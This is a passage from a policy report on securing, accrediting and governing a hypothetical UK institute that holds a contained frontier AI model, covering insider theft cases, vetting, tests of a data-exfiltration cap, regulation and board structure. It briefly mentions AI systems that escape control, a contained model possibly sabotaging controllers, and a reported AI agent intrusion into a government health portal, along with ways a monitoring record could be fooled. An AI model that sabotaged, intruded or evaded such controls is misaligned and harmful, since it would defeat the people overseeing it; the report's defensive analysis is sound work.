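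In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The judge later threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but the theft counts stood (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to a day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). His lawyers had argued that the files were personal notes, and The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded them to anyone. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

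The other cases are less complete. Elon Musk's company xAI accused an engineer, Xuechen Li, of stealing its "entire code base". Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer conceded that the court would issue a temporary restraining order. xAI also sued OpenAI, where Li had intended to work. A judge dismissed that suit for good in June 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything (Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that the judge held that asking a new hire about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. The ruling didn't address whether Li took the code. If the accusation is true, xAI should have compartmentalised its code so that no engineer could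 copy all of it.

A grand jury also indicted Weibao Wang, a former Apple engineer, over files on autonomous systems. The Department of Justice's *Former Apple Employee Charged With Theft Of Trade Secrets* mentions that Wang had signed a confidentiality agreement. Such agreements help an employer in court but don't stop a download. Limits on bulk copying, with an alert to a second person, would have been more useful against the conduct prosecutors allege.

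These cases provide little evidence of how vetting would perform against a professional spy. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It still went unnoticed for a year and a half. An agent with training and a state's support would probably do better, and might never appear in court records.

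### What a private employer can't find out

Unlike a company, a government can look up an applicant in its intelligence files and prosecute anyone who lies on the form. Thiergart and colleagues say their levels are the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearances, but aren't sure they are strong enough for SL5.

Privacy law restricts employers further. The draft names three American laws that may make its monitoring difficult:

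- California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report.
- The California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA) lets staff see the personal data that a large employer holds about them and, with exceptions, have it deleted.
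- The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, which the entrance to a Red Zone may depend on.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites US Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. Lyons said that ICRAA's right to a copy of the report can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see the resulting assessment.

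The institute is in the UK, so these laws matter only if it hires in those states. But British data protection law also gives staff access to the records their employer keeps on them, with some exceptions, and requires monitoring to be proportionate. For most jobs, a British employer can get only a basic criminal-record check, which leaves out older convictions that the law treats as spent. English courts enforce only reasonable limits on an employee's later jobs, so the institute probably couldn't ban a departing custodian from AI work for five years.

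UK national security vetting goes much further. Its two main levels for access to secrets are Security Check, which covers criminal, financial and Security Service (MI5) records, and Developed Vetting, which adds a long interview and a closer look at the person's finances. Developed Vetting is the nearest equivalent to SenL-5. But a government body or an approved contractor has to sponsor each applicant, so people can't apply on their own and an ordinary company can't apply for them. Applicants also usually need to have lived in the UK for several years.

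The institute should therefore ask its public funder early on whether the government would sponsor the 12 people at SenL-4 and SenL-5. If it won't, the institute has to rely more on the two-person rule, which doesn't require knowing anyone's past. In the US, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists help with personnel vetting among the kinds of support agencies may offer AI companies. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access.

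### The cost in talent and openness

Many of the people an AI institute wants to hire are foreign, and strict vetting may drive them away. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were born or educated abroad. China, the country such laboratories fear most, actively recruits these researchers, so treating every foreigner as a suspect could push talent there.

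In the talk *Security*, Thiergart similarly said that US clearances take too long for AI companies, which employ many foreign engineers who are hard to replace. Clearances also reduce openness, because a researcher who has to report every foreign contact may stop going to conferences. Mistakes in a world-model last longer when fewer outsiders discuss it.

Restrictions based on nationality can also take effect abruptly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Under US law almost everyone at a British institute is a foreign person, so one that licenses an American model should plan for losing access overnight.

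The usual reply is that graded vetting limits the burden to a few posts. Just Security proposes simple checks for most staff, a closer review for people who query unreleased models, and rigorous scrutiny only for the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards. The review would consider conduct, such as regular travel to certain countries or business ties there, rather than nationality alone. US defence export rules already allow companies to screen some foreign staff this way.

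For the institute at SL4, this reply is mostly convincing. Only 12 of the 40 staff have to be interviewed, and foreign researchers can hold any of the posts. But the duty to report foreign contacts starts at SenL-3, so it applies to 26 people. The institute should limit this duty to close or continuing relationships and unusual approaches, so that staff don't have to report casual conversations at conferences. At SL5 the reply is much weaker, because the escort rule moves the same 26 people into the top level.

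### Evaluators and inspectors

Some outsiders need access because their job is to check the institute's work. They bring their own risks, since the institute didn't hire them and may know little about them. Mistral's own vetting, for example, would not have covered the outsider who apparently leaked its model.

Inspectors who only want to check a product can do so in their own offices, as customers do, without entering the Red Zone. Access becomes difficult when someone wants to test the contained model itself, for example to see whether it tries to sabotage controllers.

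A framework from a British defence think tank, RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, deals with this problem. It recommends a shared vocabulary for levels of access (black-box, grey-box and white-box) and a matrix that relates access to risk. Evaluators should get the least access that their task requires, see as little data as possible and lose their access after a set time. The institute could apply these principles as follows:

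| Access | What the evaluator can do | Conditions at the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Ask the model questions and read its answers | A terminal in a Red Zone office, one escort, up to a week |
| Grey-box | Also see some of its workings, such as its reasoning | The same, with a log of everything shown |
| White-box | Study the weights and the activity inside the model | Approved code in the enclave, two custodians, a fixed end date |

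White-box access takes up a lot of a small organisation's staff time. A two-week visit would occupy two custodians for ten working days each, which is half of the institute's custodian time. The institute would be tempted to offer black-box access instead, even when the question requires more. RUSI's first recommendation is that security concerns shouldn't get in the way of evaluations that are critical to safety. So the institute should reserve custodian time for evaluators in its annual plan, before they request access.

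Evaluators also have to be able to take their findings out of the facility. Their report goes through the same release review as everything else, so the institute could use that review to suppress unfavorable findings. The contract should let the institute remove only specific kinds of secrets, such as details of the weights or a customer's weak points, and should set a deadline for doing so.

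## Accrediting and testing the facility's security

Before the supplier hands over a copy of its model, it will want to know whether the institute's walls, links and vetting work. A list of what the institute has bought doesn't answer that. For each security requirement, the institute needs:

1. a written claim that is precise enough to be wrong
2. evidence for the claim, such as drawings, purchase records or a proof
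3. a test by people who didn't design or install the control
4. a decision by someone who can refuse
5. new tests at set intervals and after changes

Accreditation is step 4 applied to the whole site. A responsible authority formally decides that the facility meets its security standard. Without the other steps, that decision would rest only on the authority's opinion.

### Testing the cap on outgoing data

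The limit on data leaving the weight enclave is a good example because testing it produces a number. Thiergart and colleagues require both the limit and tests in which someone tries to get data out. But they let each organisation decide how often to test, so a site that tested once every ten years would comply.

The institute set its limit at 32 kbit/s so that stealing the rounded weights would take about two years. Its claim could read: "In any hour, at most 14.4 megabytes leave the enclave through all exits combined, whatever software is running inside." The last clause matters because a thief would probably control some of that software. The evidence is the device's circuit diagram, the data sheet for its clock, the proof that its program never exceeds the limit, and a list of every cable that crosses the enclave's boundary.

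Outside inspectors then open the device, compare it with the diagram and measure the clock with their own instrument. If the clock ran twice as fast as it should, the cap would double and the proof would still be valid. The inspectors also trace every cable by hand. The institute can check their work by leaving one undocumented cable for them to find. This is worth doing because security assessments can be unreliable. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report on security rules in other industries, cites research showing that some of the scanners assessors used on payment-card systems missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

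For the attempted transfer, the institute replaces the weights with a file of random numbers, which is worthless to a thief and impossible to compress. The testers get administrator access to the enclave's servers. The institute switches off its monitoring software, since the cap has to work without it. For 24 hours the testers send out as much data as they can, while a computer on the other side counts what arrives. They also restart the device repeatedly to check whether it lets through a burst of data each time.

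At 32 kbit/s, at most 346 megabytes should arrive in a day. Suppose that much arrives through the main link, but the testers find that the servers' management network also sends status messages to a log outside the enclave at 4 kbit/s. That adds 43 megabytes and cuts the theft time to 21 months. The excess is small, but it shows that the claimed limit is false, and another forgotten channel might be much faster. The institute moves the log behind the cap, and the testers start again.

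| Step | Entry in the institute's record |
|---|---|
| Hardware inspection, 4 March | Device matches diagram; clock correct; inspectors found the planted cable |
| First transfer test, 5 March | 389 MB in 24 hours against a limit of 346 MB: fail |
| Repair, 12 March | Management log now behind the cap |
| Second transfer test, 17 March | 345 MB in 24 hours: pass |
| Decision, 20 March | Accepted, with the name of the person responsible |
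| Next test | 17 September, or earlier if the device, the cables or the model change |

The testers should also repeat the transfer with the monitoring on and without warning the staff, to see how long the security team takes to notice. The cap only slows a transfer, so it helps only if someone notices in time to stop it.

A new model counts as a change because the claim covers only transfer speed, and the institute cares how long it would take to steal the model. If the supplier sends a model half the size, the cap still works but a thief needs only half as long. Theft would also be faster if someone found a way to round weights to 2 bits without ruining the model. The institute therefore needs a separate claim about theft time, which it recalculates whenever either of these happens.

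Some tests can be run much more often. The median break-in in AISI's results cost $168, which suggests that an AI model could cheaply attack a copy of the institute's ordinary network every week. People still have to do the physical checks, such as opening the boxes and tracing the cables.

### When the security officer accredits the site

Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, has a serious weakness at step 4, the decision to accredit the facility. It lets the organisation's own chief security officer or site security manager make that decision, whereas a government official makes it for an American SCIF.

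The institute's security officer helps to approve every movement of the weights, holds a share of the key and chose many of the controls. To refuse accreditation, the officer would have to find fault with their own work. A refusal that caused a three-month delay would also cost £2.7 million at the institute's rate of spending, and the officer would have to explain this to the people who set the officer's salary.

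Self-assessment has had poor results in other industries. Mitch and colleagues describe how the US health department relied on it in the early years of HIPAA, the law that protects medical records. When the department began auditing a sample of organisations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Department of Defense also let its contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found contractors without multifactor authentication, a basic measure that requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win contracts.

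A government accreditor could refuse accreditation without losing money, and would know about attacks that intelligence agencies keep secret. A government that accredited the site might also be more willing to help secure it. Thiergart and colleagues say private organisations may need such help with vetting, better network encryptors and trusted chip suppliers.

But public bodies can also do this job badly. The number of HIPAA investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches increased. The US government's cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants went more than a decade without an update, and the law behind the regime expired in 2023. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, became so slow that some agencies used services it hadn't approved. A two-year wait for accreditation would close the institute, just as a refusal would.

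The institute may not be able to get government accreditation. British companies can obtain a Facility Security Clearance, but normally only for a contract that involves material classified SECRET or above. Without such a contract, the institute should let outsiders who already have some power over it decide whether to accredit the facility. The supplier controls the key server, so it can withhold the key to the weights until it has seen the test results. The public funder can withhold a payment. Both want the project to go ahead, so they aren't ideal judges, but neither would be assessing its own security. An NCSC-approved testing company could carry out the network tests.

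### Four ways to enforce security

A single institute can make such arrangements by contract, but covering a whole industry requires someone to set and enforce common rules. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants and electricity grids, and outlined four options for AI developers.

| Model | Who pays | Who can refuse | What it took from older industries |
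|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced government standards | Developers for compliance; taxpayers for the regulator | A new institute in the US Department of Commerce, which could halt training or release | Inspections and suspensions from nuclear power; site security plans from chemical plants |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal customers, including the cost of an assessor; taxpayers for the programme office | An extended FedRAMP office, which could withhold or revoke authorisation | FedRAMP's impact levels and accredited assessors |
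| Industry certifying body | Member companies | A committee of the body, which could remove a certificate and publicise the reason | The payment-card industry's shared standard and audits |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers, as much as they choose; taxpayers for the help | Nobody | Free security testing for defence contractors |

The enforced standards would be the strictest. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and government hackers would test the most powerful models' defences. RAND's example fines for the worst violations start at $10 million, though total fines would be capped at a share of revenue, such as 2%. Because 2% of the institute's yearly budget would be £216,000, or about a week's spending, the institute would worry much more about an order to stop work.

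Mitch and colleagues expect this approach to give the best protection against states, but its detailed standards target only SL3 and SL4. The top tier of authorisation for federal use, which covers models that handle secret data, corresponds to SL5. A company could therefore meet the mandatory standards and still be less secure than one that volunteered for secret government work.

The electricity industry shows how a voluntary body can fail. For years an industry group set voluntary reliability standards for the American grid, and some companies didn't fully follow them. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the country's largest blackout. One weak utility could destabilise the others' networks. Similarly, if one copy of a model is badly guarded, a thief can steal it however well everyone else guards theirs.

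Supporters of an industry body argue that its members understand the technology and can update the rules quickly. Companies that help write the rules may also take them more seriously than a government checklist. These benefits are plausible, but the body would have to punish the companies that fund it. RAND found too little public data to say which regimes produce the best security.

None of the four models fits the institute exactly. The mandatory model applies to developers above a threshold of training computation, so the institute, which trains no frontier model, could hold a complete copy of one and still fall outside the regime. A better rule would apply to anyone who holds the weights. Until such a rule exists, the institute's closest option is a version of the federal model in which its public funder replaces the federal customer and makes accreditation a condition of the grant.

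### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU imposes the most direct legal duty. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but doesn't specify a security level. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must also report serious incidents, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A British institute that sells only battery controllers doesn't have this duty, but its model supplier does if the supplier offers the model in the EU.

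The US Congress hasn't passed a general law on the security of model weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow what they publish. The act applies in full only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Export controls can still determine who may use an American model, as they did for Anthropic's foreign employees in June.

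The UK has no law specifically about securing model weights. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes the government's code for AI systems as voluntary, though it is the basis for an international technical standard. AISI can't force companies to share their models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it depends on the laboratories' goodwill. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of independent checks of safety claims, enforceable containment and a power to stop dangerous work.

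The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may change some of this. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports that ministers will amend it to deal with AI systems that escape control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), however, commits the government only to exploring such changes, including ways to report serious incidents and near misses. Reporting rules also depend on someone noticing the incident. Muncaster quotes Carla Baker, policy director at a security company, as saying that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government health portal took months to detect and disclose.

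The bill, as introduced in 2025, would also let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services. The institute would be an obvious candidate if a hundred grid operators relied on its world-model.

For now, the institute's strictest duties will probably come from its contracts. British data protection law requires it to secure personal data, such as vetting files, but model weights aren't normally personal data. The licence should therefore state the security level, the tests and who may see the results. It should also give AISI permission to test the contained model on site, because AISI has no right to demand this.

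### The UK's secure infrastructure programme

A research programme run jointly by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI and the NCSC may provide public help with the technical side. In *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information published on 29 January, the UK government mainly asked companies and researchers how they judge and handle risks to model weights, sensitive data and system settings, and which technologies could improve protection, at what cost and how soon.

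The call also asked what evidence or testing would give people confidence in a solution, and who would buy it. Finding buyers is difficult because an institute with sixteen chips is a tiny market. Its eight possible research areas included guarded links between networks with different levels of trust, monitoring of the fast connections between AI chips, and ways to confirm that a system is running exactly the approved weights.

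Replies to the UK government's call were due by 28 February. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group that promotes hardware protection for data in use, published its reply the day before the deadline. The trade association techUK organised a discussion for its members, described in its *Member roundtable*. The government planned to use the replies to choose research priorities and design technical pilots. It said it might publish a summary, but its page for the call still showed none in May.

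In October the Cabinet Office promised to give more details "in the coming months" about support for AI verification, which means checking claims about how people have built and tested AI systems. DSIT wasn't among the four bodies that issued the announcement, so the institute should first find out which department now runs the infrastructure programme. It could then offer its data cap as a pilot, because the cap is cheap, its test gives a clear result, and other sites could copy it.

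### Checking a site from outside

Inspectors see a site only on the days they visit. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes a way to check security between visits. Chips would prove what software they are running, as some already can, and the site would combine these attestations with access records and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could check. A laboratory could then show a regulator that it was continuously meeting its security requirements, without revealing its model.

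The institute could begin with a fairly simple version. Every day it collects the chips' attestations, the door log and the camera footage, and calculates a fingerprint:

today's fingerprint = H(yesterday's fingerprint, today's records)

H is a standard cryptographic function that turns any amount of data into a 32-byte fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same fingerprint. The institute sends the inspector only the fingerprints, which reveal nothing useful about the records. If the institute deletes a January door entry in March, every fingerprint from that January day onwards changes and no longer matches the inspector's list.

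On the next visit, the inspector picks some days, watches the footage on site and compares it with the door log. If someone entered without a log entry on five days of the year, checking 30 random days would have only about a 35% chance of catching at least one of them. Software could instead compare every day's footage with the log and report only the number of mismatches. The inspector would need to approve that software and receive an attestation that the approved program was the one running.

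The SL5 draft bans cameras in Red Zones, so any cameras would have to be outside, facing the doors. They would show how many people went in and whether anyone carried out a server, but not what happened at the desks. Seals and tamper sensors would have to protect the machines inside.

The fingerprints show that nobody changed the records later, but the records may have been false from the start. For example, a camera could be filming a photograph of an empty corridor. An undeclared server would send no attestation, which is another reason for inspectors to count machines and cables. Attestation also depends on the chipmaker, whose guarantees don't cover attacks with a physical probe.

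Aarne argues that much of the technology exists, but that the field still needs research and precise standards before governments can require the technology or make agreements about it. The chained records don't depend on that research or those standards, and the institute could also use them to record changes to its world-models. A grid operator could then confirm that two people had approved each change to its own file, without seeing any other customer's data.

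## Legal form, board and decisions to release

Even with a secure site, the institute's own leaders could sell the work it protects, publish it or give it to the wrong customer. ARIA expected the methods it planned to fund to carry "substantial misuse risks", so it also set conditions on who would run the organisation.

### What ARIA required

Both 2025 calls required the host to be a UK non-profit with a diverse board. The board's sole mission would be to ensure that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing AI were made "in service of humanity and society at large". ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) had used the word "sole". A later version, ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, changed it to "key" and no longer described the host as a non-profit, but the 2025 calls restored both terms. With a sole mission, the board could not cite another mission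 to justify trading safety for income.

For-profit companies and universities could not host the work directly. ARIA explained in a footnote that it didn't expect them to meet its criteria for "robust organisational governance and security". Either could instead set up an affiliated non-profit, which could share its founder's branding, staff, money and licences but needed a separate board and legal structure.

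The governance part of this argument is fairly convincing. Neither an ordinary British company nor a university can make the safe release of AI its only mission. A company's directors must promote its success for the benefit of its shareholders, and a university's governing body is responsible for students, teaching and dozens of unrelated subjects.

The security argument for excluding companies and universities is weaker. Frontier AI companies already guard the models that a host would need, and many defence contractors are businesses. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory, which does classified defence research. A new charity with 40 staff has no security record. Allowing the host to affiliate with a company also undermines the exclusion, because a board that relies on one company for its model, staff and money will find it hard to refuse that company's requests.

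ARIA's current call for verified security software is open to industry and universities. This is consistent with the earlier rule, since the new call doesn't ask anyone to host a contained frontier model. But nobody has tested the rule in practice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably not have selected any team for the cancelled £18 million grant. He expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway, so the cancellation is not evidence for or against any of the governance proposals.

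### Four legal forms

A non-profit in England and Wales can take several legal forms. The table compares the four most relevant to the institute. A company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders, and each promises to pay a small sum, usually £1, if the company fails.

| Form | Who controls it | What locks its assets | Raising money | Changing its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable incorporated organisation (CIO) | Trustees alone, or trustees and a wider voting membership | Charity law | Grants and loans, but no shares | Members vote; the Charity Commission must consent and register the change |
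| Charitable company limited by guarantee | Members and trustees | Charity law | Grants and loans, but no shares | 75% of members' votes, the Commission's consent and registration at Companies House |
| Community interest company (CIC) | Directors, with members or shareholders | A permanent lock set by statute | Grants, loans and, in some cases, shares | Members vote, but the company must still benefit the community |
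| Charitable trust | Trustees | The trust deed and charity law | Mainly grants | Depends on the deed; often needs the Commission's consent |

The trust is the easiest legal form to rule out. According to the Charity Commission's guidance *Charity types*, an unincorporated charity can't sign contracts in its own name, and its trustees are personally liable for what it does. Few people would accept that liability for an organisation with 40 employees and a model that states want to steal.

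A CIC can sell shares, but the *Community Interest Companies Guidance* caps total dividends to private investors at 35% of profits. Even with that cap, investors will want more sales. The accountancy body ICAEW points out that a CIC can't be a charity, so it doesn't get the tax advantages that charities do.

That leaves the CIO and the charitable company. A CIO answers to one regulator and has less paperwork. ICAEW considers a company more suitable for a charity that needs loans or belongs to a group of organisations. Lenders can check a public register for existing claims on a company's equipment, but there is no such register for CIOs. The institute may want to borrow against its chips or set up a trading subsidiary, so the company is the better choice.

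### What the locks leave open

The *Charities Act 2011* requires the Charity Commission's written consent before a charitable company changes its purposes or what happens to its property when it closes. Without that consent, the change has no effect. The Commission must also approve new benefits for trustees. But its guidance *Charitable companies* says a charity can change how trustees are appointed without permission. Someone who wanted to take over the institute would therefore change who appoints the board rather than the institute's purposes.

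Suppose the institute's nine trustees are also its only members, and five of them are enough for a valid meeting. Changing the articles, the company's rulebook, requires 75% of the votes cast at the meeting. If only five trustees attend, four of them could therefore rewrite the appointment rules.

Local Trust, a charity that supported community groups, warns that members who write their own asset lock can also amend it, though they can require a large majority to do so. The Commission's guidance also allows a charity to require an outsider's approval, such as its founder's. The institute should require outside consent for any change to the appointment rules or to the consent clause itself, because otherwise the four trustees could delete that clause first and then change the rules.

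Asset locks also protect the value of property but do not keep it secret. A CIC may sell an asset to anyone at full market value because it keeps the money. If the institute were a CIC, the lock would not stop it from selling its proof-search methods to a foreign company for a fair £50 million. Charities can also sell property if the sale serves their purposes. The institute therefore needs a separate rule on who may receive dangerous methods, whatever the price.

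### When boards face pressure

In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board had full legal authority over the company but couldn't run it without the staff. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

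The institute would have a similar problem if its supplier and senior researchers sided with a dismissed chief executive. The board should therefore name a deputy who can take over at once. The model licence should belong to the institute and not depend on who leads it. The people who hold the key cards should know whose instructions to follow.

OpenAI restructured in 2025 after long negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Its business became a public benefit corporation, an American type of company that has a public mission as well as a profit motive. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares. Several of the terms could be useful to the institute:

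- The Foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors, according to Mondaq's summary.
- On safety and security, the company's board must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, under the agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025).
- The Foundation's safety committee can stop a release, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings and receives all the safety information its directors get, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

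The Foundation would also keep its control of the board if it sold its 26% stake, because it holds a special class of share (Bracy, in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, 2026). A mission lock requires this separation of control from financial interest. It also means the Foundation could control the company without having any financial stake in its success.

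The campaign group Not For Private Gain welcomed the rule on safety decisions as "a critical foundational requirement". But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set a minimum of two Foundation directors who don't. The *OpenAI Report Card* found that the Foundation had exactly two such directors out of eleven a year later. The second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen had already called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

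Anthropic became a public company on 19 November 2026. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint a majority of its directors. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Stokel-Walker. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anyone who copies this design should first check who can abolish it. There is also no public example yet of directors chosen by the trust overruling both the founders and stock-market investors.

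The wording of a mission makes little difference by itself. Lévesque (2026) notes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all promise to benefit humanity. A mission specific enough for a trustee to break, such as "never release a general method for meeting harmful specifications", would be more useful for the institute.

Non-profits without a commercial arm avoid the conflict with shareholders. Yoshua Bengio, who was scientific director of ARIA's programme, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with money from philanthropists, to build AI that is safe by design. It resembles the institute in purpose, but it is too young to show much about how its board would handle a serious dispute.

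ARIA named the Francis Crick Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as examples of bodies that universities could help to create. The Crick, a biomedical laboratory in London, is a charitable company founded by the Medical Research Council, Cancer Research UK, the Wellcome Trust and three London universities. Having six founders makes it harder for any one of them to control the organisation, so the Crick is a good example of how to share control, though not of how to guard a frontier AI model.

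The Alan Turing Institute shows that charitable status doesn't protect an institute from pressure by its public funder. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told it to concentrate on defence and warned that the government might review its funding. Its chief executive announced her departure that September.

### The institute's board

The institute could have five members and nine trustees. The members would be organisations, such as a scientific academy, an engineering institution and a consumer group, none of which would supply the model or much of the money. The members would appoint three trustees each year for three-year terms. Together, the trustees should understand proofs, security, power grids and law, and at least two should come from outside these fields.

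Fixed terms give less protection than they appear to, because company law lets a simple majority of members remove a director at any time, whatever the articles say about terms of office. Three of the five members could therefore dismiss the whole board. This power is useful if the board fails, but it makes the choice of members more important than the choice of trustees. Outside organisations may also pay little attention until something goes wrong.

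The chief executive would attend board meetings but not vote. Three trustees would form a release committee, with rights modelled on Kolter's at OpenAI. The security officer and the head of the checker team would meet the committee every month without the chief executive present. The committee could read any log or message from the supplier, and would have its own budget for outside testers. If all its information came from the chief executive, the committee would have no independent way to notice a lack of candour.

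Trustees are usually unpaid, which limits how much they can do. If the committee handles ten difficult requests a year and each takes half a day to read and discuss, that is five days' work for each trustee on top of ordinary meetings. The Charity Commission would have to authorise paying them. The institute should therefore leave routine releases to staff.

ARIA also wanted outsiders to test the host's governance. Its 2024 call for social scientists and lawyers offered £3.4 million for work that included designing decision procedures an AI organisation could write into its bylaws. ARIA suggested that these teams could "game out" the host's structure. The institute could spend one day a year on a similar exercise, such as rehearsing what the board would do if the supplier threatened to withdraw the model unless the board approved a release.

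### Keeping inventions from leaving

Under ARIA's standard terms, grant recipients own what they invent but must give the inventors preference when they license it. ARIA also limits the shares and royalties that recipients can take in return. These terms help researchers start companies, which is sensible for most inventions. They are unsuitable for a secret method, because a researcher who left to start a company would have preference in licensing it. ARIA let bidders for the £18 million grant propose different terms, and the institute should exempt its general proof methods from the preference.

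If an overseas company acquires inventions that ARIA funded, or buys the UK organisation that owns them, it has to pay a fee to the UK (ARIA (2024)). The fee gives taxpayers a return but doesn't prevent the transfer. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block acquisitions of sensitive companies and technology, including intellectual property, but only if the government knows about the deal.

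An exclusive licence can have almost the same effect as a sale. Suppose two engineers found a company and get exclusive rights to use the institute's proof-search method for energy. The institute still owns the method, but it can no longer use it for its own grid customers without the company's permission. Anyone who buys the company gains that control too. The institute could prevent this with the following rules:

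- It licenses finished controllers and certificates, but never general proof methods.
- Every licence is non-exclusive and covers a named use.
- A licensee can't pass the product on, and the licence ends if the licensee gets a new owner.
- Spin-off companies that need the proof methods send their problems to the institute and receive the results.

The institute must also plan for its own closure. Under its rules, a charity that closes usually gives its remaining property to another charity with similar purposes, which might keep secret methods on an ordinary office server. The institute should give its money to a similar charity, destroy its copy of the weights, and pass on its methods only to an equally secure organisation. If there is no such organisation, it should destroy the methods too.

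### Who decides on a release

ARIA wanted the host to review papers, remote access through an application programming interface (API), commercial licences and model weights before releasing them, even to other teams in the same programme. The institute's procedure could have five steps:

1. An employee files a request with the exact files, the recipients and the reason.
2. The security officer looks for secrets, customers' weak points and hidden data.
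3. A safety reviewer from another project tries to misuse the material.
4. Either reviewer can veto the release. The proposer can appeal to the release committee, which also decides the cases that staff can't approve.
5. The institute records the files' fingerprint, both reviews, any votes and dissent, the decision, and a date for looking at it again.

The chief executive can stop a release but can't approve one alone or overrule a veto. How strict the review should be depends mostly on whether the institute can undo the release.

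| Request | Can the institute undo it? | Extra check | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | No | Would it help someone meet a harmful specification? | Both reviewers; the committee if it describes a general method |
| Code | No, once public | Rebuild it on a clean machine and look for hidden data | Both reviewers; the committee if it contains a general method |
| API access | Yes, but users keep the answers | Confirm users' identities and limit their requests | Both reviewers |
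| Licence | Partly: it can end the contract, but copies may remain | Find out who owns the buyer | Both reviewers; the full board if the buyer is overseas |
| Weights of a narrow controller | No | Run the checker on the exact file | Both reviewers and a grid engineer |
| Weights of the contained model or a version of it | No | None | Nobody at the institute |

The air gap rules out remote access to the contained model, so API access would cover only separate services, such as a public copy of the checker. Experiments may also need approval, even if the institute doesn't plan to release anything. ARIA's 2024 call mentions experiments that might leak powerful malware.

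Reviewers have a reason to refuse too often, because they take the blame for a harmful release but few people hear about a useful paper they stopped. Each veto should therefore come with written reasons within 20 working days, and the committee should review all vetoes once a year. If someone finds a flaw in the published checker, two authorised people should be able to issue a warning the same day, because customers may be relying on false proofs and delay is more dangerous than disclosure.

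### A request to publish

On 3 May, an engineer asks to publish a paper and code about the battery controller. The material consists of the world-model with its certificate, the real limits of the customer's grid, and a new search method that finds proofs in a tenth of the usual time.

On 10 May, the security officer reports that the real limits would show an attacker how large a power loss the grid can survive. The engineer replaces them with invented figures, and the customer agrees to the new version.

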